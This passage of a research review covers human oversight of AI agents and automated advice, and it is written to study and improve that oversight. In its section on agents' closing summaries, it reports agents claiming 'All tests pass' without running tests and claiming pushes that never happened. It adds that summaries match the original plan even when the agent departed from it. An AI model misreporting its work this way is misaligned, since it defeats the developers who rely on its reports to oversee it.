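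Nurses who viewed the explanations more often tended to be more satisfied (r = 0.456). Shia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause, because satisfied nurses may be more willing to look. The schedules themselves also improved, which gave nurses good reason to be happier whether or not they viewed the explanations. The share of night shifts worked by inexperienced nurses, who made up 27% of the workforce, fell from 42% to 27%.

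The researchers didn't test whether nurses understood the explanations, which were easy to misunderstand. The SHAP values explained the predicted workload, but a separate program drew up the schedule from these predictions, staffing rules and nurses' preferences. A nurse could read the chart correctly and still not know why she was working Saturday night and her colleague wasn't. For privacy, the explanations also left out colleagues' data. Yet 122 nurses said the explanations helped them understand their shifts, at least 40 more than the number who regularly viewed them.

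The nurses were the ones being scheduled, so their managers were closer to being operators. One manager reported fewer complaints because they could show the SHAP explanation to anyone who questioned a shift. This helps if the schedule is right, but the explanation could also persuade a nurse to drop a valid complaint.

Schedule errors fell from 18.3% to 4.8%. Shia and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to people checking the schedules with the help of SHAP, but the software also enforced rest periods and staffing rules automatically. Every department had the explanations, so the study can't show how many errors would have remained without them.

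### What developers check instead of the trace

Developers who use AI agents can review an agent's plan, reasoning, action log, finished code and closing summary. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about which of these they used. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. The few who looked at reasoning or action logs skimmed them.

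The researchers suspect this was partly because developers gave their agents small tasks, which made it easy to wait and review the result. Even then, many relied on shortcuts. They read the plan they had agreed with the agent and assumed the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof that the code worked, or skimmed a summary for anything odd. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, found that it "looked legit" and released it.

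Developers checked more when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems depended on, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. This is similar to the proposal to show more detail in serious cases, but the developers chose how closely to look and spent the extra time on the code. They also had to review some code several times because an agent asked to fix one problem could change something else, so an estimate of reading time that counts each case once would be too low.

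Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One person scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another checked an AI's work carefully at first, then stopped after it had done well. Some said they deliberately checked unimportant work less carefully, but others realised only afterwards that they hadn't been checking. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

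Such interviews reveal habits that an experiment with a fixed set of displays would miss. They can't show how many errors the habits let through, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked for the same company as their interviewers. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the workload, which seems fair. Whether the shortcuts are safe depends on how well a summary or a set of tests can replace a proper review.

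### Summaries that agents write about their own work

A coding agent usually ends a session with a message about what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the recorded actions in 5,851 real sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and a typical message made four claims. On average, the messages referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the actions from the message alone scored an average of 0.20 out of 1.

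Both numbers mostly reflect how short the messages are. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a message with four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions, however informative it was. A reconstruction that listed four actions could score no more than about 0.13. Few readers would want a message to list every file the agent opened anyway. The share of actions left out was also a poor warning sign, because it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

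More worryingly, some of the claims had no support in the log. One message read "All tests pass" although the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. According to another, the agent had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. The first message would reassure a developer who takes passing tests as proof, and they would discover the problem only by looking for the test results.

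Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36%. They had deliberately drawn the sample from different categories, so this isn't an estimate for all claims. A language model labelled 67% of the same claims as supported, but its verdicts agreed with the human ones only slightly more often than chance would predict, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts on the full set. An organisation that wants an AI to check its agents' reports should first test that AI against human verdicts.

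The messages also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation is built into the measure. If the log contains every planned step in order, a message can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so only sessions that departed from the plan could show the effect. The comparison also used only six broad types of action. But if the tendency is real, a developer who checks the message against the plan could find that the two agree even though the agent did something else.

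### Errors that pass the tests

Dissanayake and colleagues studied whether people inspect code further when it passes automatic checks. They had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on some tasks. On others, it contained either a defect that made the checks fail or a silent defect that passed them. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they typed and clicked, and their heart activity.

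Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks, others never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some saw such evidence but misinterpreted it.

Records of clicks and reading time are weak evidence that someone has checked an output properly. Suppose an agent writes a function that lists a customer's payments in order of time but drops one of any two payments made in the same second. Testing it on ten payments made at different times will always produce a correct list. To find the flaw, a developer would have to think to try two simultaneous payments and then notice that one was missing. A developer who ran the ordinary test five times would look just as busy in the records as one who was looking for the flaw.

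The researchers controlled what the agent produced, so the comparison is better evidence about cause than the interviews are. A visible failure seems to prompt people to look harder. It also shows them that something is wrong and may show them where, so some of its benefit could come from making the defect easier to find.

### Checking a web agent's log

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people use an agent's full log, which contains much of what a summary leaves out. They used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, a text description of every action, summaries of groups of actions and a series of screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

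They first watched people run three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, people and the agent together made mistakes in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three people noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price.

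Nine of the 12 people found the material too wordy, repetitive or hard to relate to what the agent was doing. But people also missed errors for reasons that a shorter log wouldn't have fixed. One person read in the log that the agent had added three items to an order and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

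Next, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to judge the results of finished tasks. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions. Another was a short text with phrases linked to the relevant screenshots. The last was a specification listing the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. However, the specification took nearly nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the others.

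Each format came with its own tasks, so the ranking may partly reflect which tasks were easier. People's reasons for accepting wrong answers are more informative than the ranking. Half of the participants accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price, and an overview of the steps won't show the error. The eight people who ranked the displays for checking put the original log first on average, though it came last when all 12 ranked the displays by preference.

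For the final study, the researchers combined the original log with a specification. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant lines and screenshots. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with the original log and four with the redesigned view, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages in the paper.

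| | Original log | Redesigned view |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

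Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report this as an effect size of 0.18 standard deviations (g = 0.18), where 0.2 counts as small. The rise came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the original log. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

When people caught a wrong answer, they were 41 seconds faster with the redesigned view (g = −0.65, 95% interval from −1.54 to 0.12), though the data are also compatible with no difference in speed. Across all answers, people were only 12 seconds faster (g = −0.29).

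Confidence after missing an error rose by more than a point (g = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88). People using the original log were less sure after accepting a wrong answer than after accepting a right one, so a manager could have sent the least confident approvals for a second look. This difference disappeared with the redesigned view, though each average for missed errors comes from only 11 decisions.

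The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers based them on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. A display generated automatically from the same log would have the same weakness. Designers could reduce the risk by showing a tick only when a separate check confirms that the requirement was met, and a question mark when the agent's account is the only evidence.

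Everyday users might catch fewer errors than these participants did. People in the final study could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves to check the answer. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in ordinary life, especially when little was at stake.

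## Tests of fitting explanation depth to workload

The proposal to shorten explanations as volume rises is a claim about busy operators, so a direct test has to vary explanation depth and workload together. It also has to include wrong outputs and count how many the operators catch. The table shows the share caught in two invented outcomes of such a test.

| | Quiet queue | Busy queue |
|---|---|---|
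| Short explanation | 50% | 40% |
| Long explanation, outcome A | 70% | 30% |
| Long explanation, outcome B | 70% | 50% |

Outcome A supports the proposal, because busy operators catch fewer errors with the long explanation than with the short one. In outcome B, the benefit of the long explanation falls from 20 points to 10 when operators are busy, but they still catch more errors with it. An organisation that shortened its explanations would then miss more errors in the cases its operators reach, though it might catch more overall if they reached many more cases. The test therefore also has to count the cases operators don't reach.

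To distinguish reliably between operators catching 40% and 50% of errors, such a test needs about 385 wrong outputs for each combination of explanation depth and workload. If 5% of outputs are wrong, as in the invented shift, that means about 7,700 outputs per combination. Most researchers avoid needing so many outputs by making the AI wrong far more often than an employer would tolerate, which gives participants more reason to check than operators have at work.

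### Supervising automated vehicles

Some of the closest tests come from research on supervising uncrewed vehicles and ships, where researchers call explanation depth "transparency". *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army, divides it into three levels. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and intends to do, such as flying a drone to a harbour by the northern route. Level 2 adds its reasons and constraints, such as strong wind on the southern route. Level 3 adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is, such as a 90% chance of arriving with enough fuel to return.

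These are different kinds of information, so a designer can leave out the middle one. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. That would be quick to read, but the operator would have no claim about the wind to check. If Fok and Weld are right that explanations help by letting people check answers, this omission could remove the most useful part.

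Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as a display adds information, because the operator has more to read. They thought the display could offset some of the added work by doing calculations for the operator. They did not expect more information to always raise trust, since an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

The prediction about workload has found little support in tests. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for sending vehicles on missions. Participants completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels, and the agent was wrong on three of every eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

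*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found an even better result with 131 students. In each of 200 missions, software recommended one of two vehicles, and the student had up to 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other. The best vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, each weighted differently. Conditions such as rain could change these numbers. The software was right 75% of the time.

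The simpler display showed how the software had weighted the three factors. The more detailed one also showed which conditions the software had included and their predicted effects on both vehicles. With the detailed display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. This fits the account based on verification effort, because the extra information saved the students arithmetic. A reasoning trace that doesn't save the reader any work may not have the same effect.

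The benefit is less clear for wrong advice. According to the same paper, two earlier experiments on this task found that transparency helped people accept correct advice more than it helped them reject incorrect advice. In a third, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), people given more transparency rejected wrong advice less often. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants in advance how reliable the software would be. More transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but they still accepted wrong advice from highly reliable software, which is the only kind most organisations would deploy.

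More detail can also lead operators to check advice less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could accept a small penalty to verify the advice with a calculator. On missions where a mistake had worse consequences, they used the calculator more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. With greater transparency, they used the calculator less, but their decisions were no more accurate and their workload didn't change. They may have treated reading the display as a form of checking.

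A follow-up, *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), suggests that how well people use the extra information may also depend on their ability to control their attention. If so, long explanations may be least helpful to people who are already struggling to keep up.

### When the situation itself gets harder

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues showed 34 professional ship navigators the output of a system that steers a ship away from collisions. The researchers created 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four displays that gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and inputs.

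The main outcome was situation awareness, which means noticing what is around the ship, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. More transparency improved awareness without raising mental workload. Complex traffic raised workload and slowed the navigators at every level of transparency, but with a more transparent display it no longer reduced their understanding of the system's reasoning. This is evidence against automatically showing less of that reasoning when a situation gets harder.

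The navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care in time-critical uses. A complex situation also differs from a long queue, because a navigator who spends longer on one difficult crossing doesn't necessarily have 30 others waiting. A navigator can also understand the system's reasoning without noticing that the system is wrong.

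The experiment is part of van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which also includes a systematic review of 17 articles. Overall, the review found that transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding workload when people supervised an agent or responded to its proposals. Results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the information into the main display. The review supports giving operators more information in general, but it can't show how the best amount changes as the queue grows.

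### Less time to decide

Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* came closer to a direct test by varying both transparency and time pressure in the same vehicle task. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice, and they caught fewer of its errors when they had 12. Greater transparency improved their use of the advice, mostly by helping them accept it when it was right. It helped less with the mistake that time pressure made more common, which was accepting wrong advice.

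A time limit still differs from a queue. Someone with 12 seconds for each mission can't save time on an easy one to spend on a hard one, as an analyst with a queue can. The participants also knew they had to make a decision on every mission, so they couldn't skip any the way an analyst can leave alerts unopened.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested when people should see an AI's advice. Participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but valid one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It always gave the same kind of brief explanation, so the study varied the timing of the advice, not the depth of explanation.

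In the main experiment, 316 people solved puzzles for 20 minutes. Half saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, while the rest saw none. Some got the AI's advice with the puzzle, some had to answer first and could then revise, some got no advice, and some got a random mix. The table leaves out the mixed group. "Flawed" advice means any recommendation other than the best medicine, and choosing an inferior medicine earns half a point.

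| | Followed flawed advice | Seconds per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no timer | 41% | 76 | 0.77 |
| Advice first, timer | 59% | 41 | 0.74 |
| Own answer first, no timer | 36% | 79 | 0.79 |
| Own answer first, timer | 44% | 55 | 0.76 |
| No advice, no timer | – | 86 | 0.66 |
| No advice, timer | – | 44 | 0.51 |

Without a timer, seeing the advice first rather than after answering alone made no clear difference. With a timer, people who saw it first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle and scored about the same, but they followed more flawed advice. At these speeds, a person could finish 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with advice first and 22 when answering alone first. An organisation with a long queue might prefer the faster method, but one whose rare errors are very serious might not, because the average score doesn't show the rise in overreliance.

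An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. The timer did not clearly increase overreliance on advice shown first (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people kept working fast after a timed block ended, which made the comparison less sensitive. This carryover is also a problem for adaptive displays, because an operator who has rushed through a busy morning may keep skimming in the afternoon, when the software starts showing full explanations again.

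### Showing more on request

Progressive disclosure means showing a short explanation first and more detail on request. The operator decides how much to read, so no one has to predict how much a busy operator can manage. In the fraud case, the analyst might see the score and the new address, open the chart if something seemed odd, and open the full trace only if they still had a question.

The analyst may never open the second layer, however. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much information to see in the vehicle task and compared this with fixed displays. Participants chose the more detailed display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when more was at stake. Letting people choose did not lead to more accurate use of the advice than a fixed display.

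Letting operators choose how much explanation to open has a weakness, because the cases that look difficult aren't always the ones the AI gets wrong. A plausible fraud alert looks easy even if it is wrong, so the analyst has no reason to open the layer that would expose the mistake. The first layer therefore has to include something that can raise doubt. A line such as "no record of an address change was found in the archive, which ends in March" might do this, but a link marked "more" doesn't.

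*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 participants read about the training data of an AI that recommended real estate. They got either a summary or a detailed account, and either saw it all at once or opened it in steps. They then rated their workload and wrote a critique of the AI, which the researcher coded for accuracy, specificity and whether it identified problems with the data.

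People who opened the detailed account in steps wrote the best critiques and reported about as much workload as those who read a summary. Those who saw all the detail at once did not consistently write better critiques than the summary readers. People found the summaries most comfortable to use, but they didn't write better critiques with them.

The result is encouraging for progressive disclosure, but it comes from only about eight people per display. With groups that small, a study would miss a difference of one standard deviation about half the time, so the finding of "about as much workload" doesn't rule out a substantial increase. Participants also had only one system to evaluate and no queue, which gave them more reason to open every layer than an analyst with 200 payments would have.

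Professionals also like the idea of layered explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany compared three explanations of one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Most preferred the SHAP chart because they found its graphics intuitive. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting what to do, although treating a patient on that basis would need caution. They found short if-then rules too superficial. The researchers recommend a quick overview with optional detail, and a SHAP chart with counterfactuals on request would fit that advice. But the participants saw static examples, so the interviews can't show how often they would open the counterfactuals on a ward.

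In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts to develop design principles for AI explanations for people who work under time pressure. They want explanations to adapt to the reader and manage the flow of information so that people can understand it. For example, a nurse would read why a dose change makes medical sense for a particular patient instead of seeing "kidney function +0.15".

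The nurses also talked about staffing and shifts. Meske and colleagues recognise that these conditions affect what explanations people need, but treat them as organisational matters outside their five design dimensions. That is reasonable for a theory, but for an exhausted nurse on a short-staffed shift, the number of patients may matter more than the wording of the explanation. The research produced ten principles and five screen mock-ups, which still need testing on nurses at work.

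### Layers in agent logs

Layered displays may help most with AI agents, which can run for hours and leave more text than anyone would read in full. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a viewer with several tabs for each agent. One tab has a feed that visually separates reasoning from actions, another shows how long the agent spent on each activity, and others show commands and technical details.

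Eight people used the AgentGUI viewer to answer questions about one agent run and an existing dashboard to answer questions about another. Both tools contained the same categories of information, and the researchers alternated which came first. With AgentGUI, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, which saved about 13 minutes over the 14 or 15 questions in a run. They also answered 93% correctly instead of 80% and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration.

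One person scored only 50% in a dashboard session. Without that session, the dashboard average would be about 84%, so the gain in accuracy depends partly on one bad result. The time saving is more convincing, particularly for questions about the files the agent produced, which people answered 74 seconds faster.

People answered these questions by finding information in the log, and they knew from the quiz where to look. An operator checking an agent's work first has to realise that there is something to look for. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a redesigned log made people slightly faster but didn't help them catch more wrong answers, so faster lookup does not by itself show better oversight.

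AgentGUI also includes an AI manager that checks an agent's files against the task and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In a test with 15 required files, one such check raised completion from 44% to 78% for one small model and from 92% to 98% for a larger one. This reduces an operator's work without shortening any explanation. The test measured only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were correct.

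*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a viewer for researchers who leave an agent working overnight. In the paper's example, an agent reads more than 120 papers, runs 46 experiments and writes 166 reports on why a prompting method sometimes fails. Along the way, it narrows six families of models to two and adopts a scoring rule that throws out partly correct answers. Both decisions affect what the findings mean, but a reader of the final report could easily miss either one.

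Atlas shows the run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its reasons. The researcher can trace a finding back to the decision that led to it, or view the same papers as a table, a timeline or a graph. The full transcript remains available. This layering is better than a plain summary because the top layer includes what the agent decided not to do.

In a study by Suh and colleagues, 14 researchers said Atlas made decisions clearer and outputs easier to understand than a standard chat workspace did, and reported substantially less workload. Workload was worth comparing because many of the researchers the team had interviewed earlier spent one to two hours or more making sense of a single run. But these ratings don't show whether participants could spot a bad decision. A stronger test would put a faulty scoring rule in the run and count how many people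 questioned it.

### Letting the software choose

If operators can't be relied on to open the right layer, the software could choose for them, for example by selecting the content. Lai and colleagues (2023) proposed selective explanations, which use people's input on a small sample of cases to predict which parts of an explanation a reader would consider relevant, and emphasise those. A fraud analyst who cares about addresses and devices would see these first. The method could save a lot of reading, but it can also hide an unexpected reason. Analysts might never have named the customer's surname as relevant, but if the score depended mainly on it, they would need to see that more than any other reason.

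Another approach is to learn when help improves decisions. Swaroop and colleagues describe a system by Noti and Chen that showed the AI's recommendation only when past decisions suggested that the AI was more likely than the person to be right. The system improved overall predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. Bhatt and colleagues assigned each kind of help a penalty and used an algorithm that tries different kinds and learns which ones help enough to justify their penalty. Buçinca and colleagues proposed using records of earlier decisions to learn when to give each kind of help.

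Training a policy requires records of which past decisions were right. A bank eventually learns about many missed frauds from customers' complaints, but it may never learn that it blocked an honest customer who then shopped elsewhere. A policy trained on these records could learn to favour explanations that persuade analysts to block payments.

The policy for when to show advice can also affect how people use it. Swaroop and colleagues found that participants without a timer followed flawed advice more often when they saw advice on only some puzzles than when they saw it on all of them. People may assume that advice they see less often is worth following. The effect did not appear among participants with a timer, perhaps because they were already relying heavily on the AI.

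Swaroop and colleagues used the same data to compare participants who followed flawed advice more often with those who followed it less often. On hard puzzles with a timer, the first group scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer alone first. The second group did about equally well either way and was faster with the advice first. Under time pressure, software could therefore require an initial answer only from people who accept too much advice, and only on hard cases. People's behaviour in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second half, but personality questionnaires did not clearly do so.

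This rule would give some busy people more work, which is the opposite of the proposal. It is also based on an exploratory analysis of roughly 23 people in each group, and nobody has yet used it to choose what people see. To apply it at work, an employer would need to know when the AI had been wrong, or plant known errors in the queue.

Software can also respond to signs of misplaced trust. In the vehicle task, *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested a message that appeared when a participant's trust was inappropriate and told them to take their time and check the display carefully. This is sensible advice for someone who has the time, but an operator with a full queue who follows it falls further behind, and one who sees it often will probably learn to dismiss it.

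### Adjusting to measured or inferred load

The most literal version of the proposal is to estimate how busy an operator is and adjust the explanation to match. Earlier systems that shifted work between people and machines used brain activity, heart rate or the number of mistakes a person made. Conklin and colleagues reject these measures for their submarine software engine because sensors are intrusive and fragile, and use data from the boat instead. For example, an open torpedo tube or three manoeuvres in an hour counts as high load, and a training exercise counts as low.

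An estimate like this will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the crew is overloaded for 20 of every 100 hours, and the software correctly marks 16 of those as overloaded but also marks 16 of the 80 calmer hours. Half of the marked hours would then be calm, and the crew would get short explanations during them despite having time for full ones. They would also get long traces during the four overloaded hours the software missed.

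An attacker might also manipulate the estimate of the crew's capacity. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals from it, including alert volume, because an intruder could influence them. But they also list alert volume among the engine's inputs for this estimate. If the engine does use it, an intruder who triggered a flood of harmless alerts could make the software hide more of the other alerts.

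Even a perfect estimate could weaken oversight over time. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who gets used to the software handling most traces may start to approve the rest without thinking. They would keep every hidden trace for later audit and regularly send some routine ones to the crew. Reviewing these samples would take up some of the time the software was meant to save, as the random checks do in the shift example.

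A cautious designer could start by using the workload estimate only to order cases and set how much detail is shown at first, with the full explanation one click away. If the estimate were wrong, the operator could still open the full explanation, but operators who don't click would miss the evidence in it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, interpret their output correctly, override it and stop the systems. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The article doesn't specify how much explanation to display, so a provider could choose a flag, a chart or a trace if it gave people these abilities. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*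 (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that recent changes postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.
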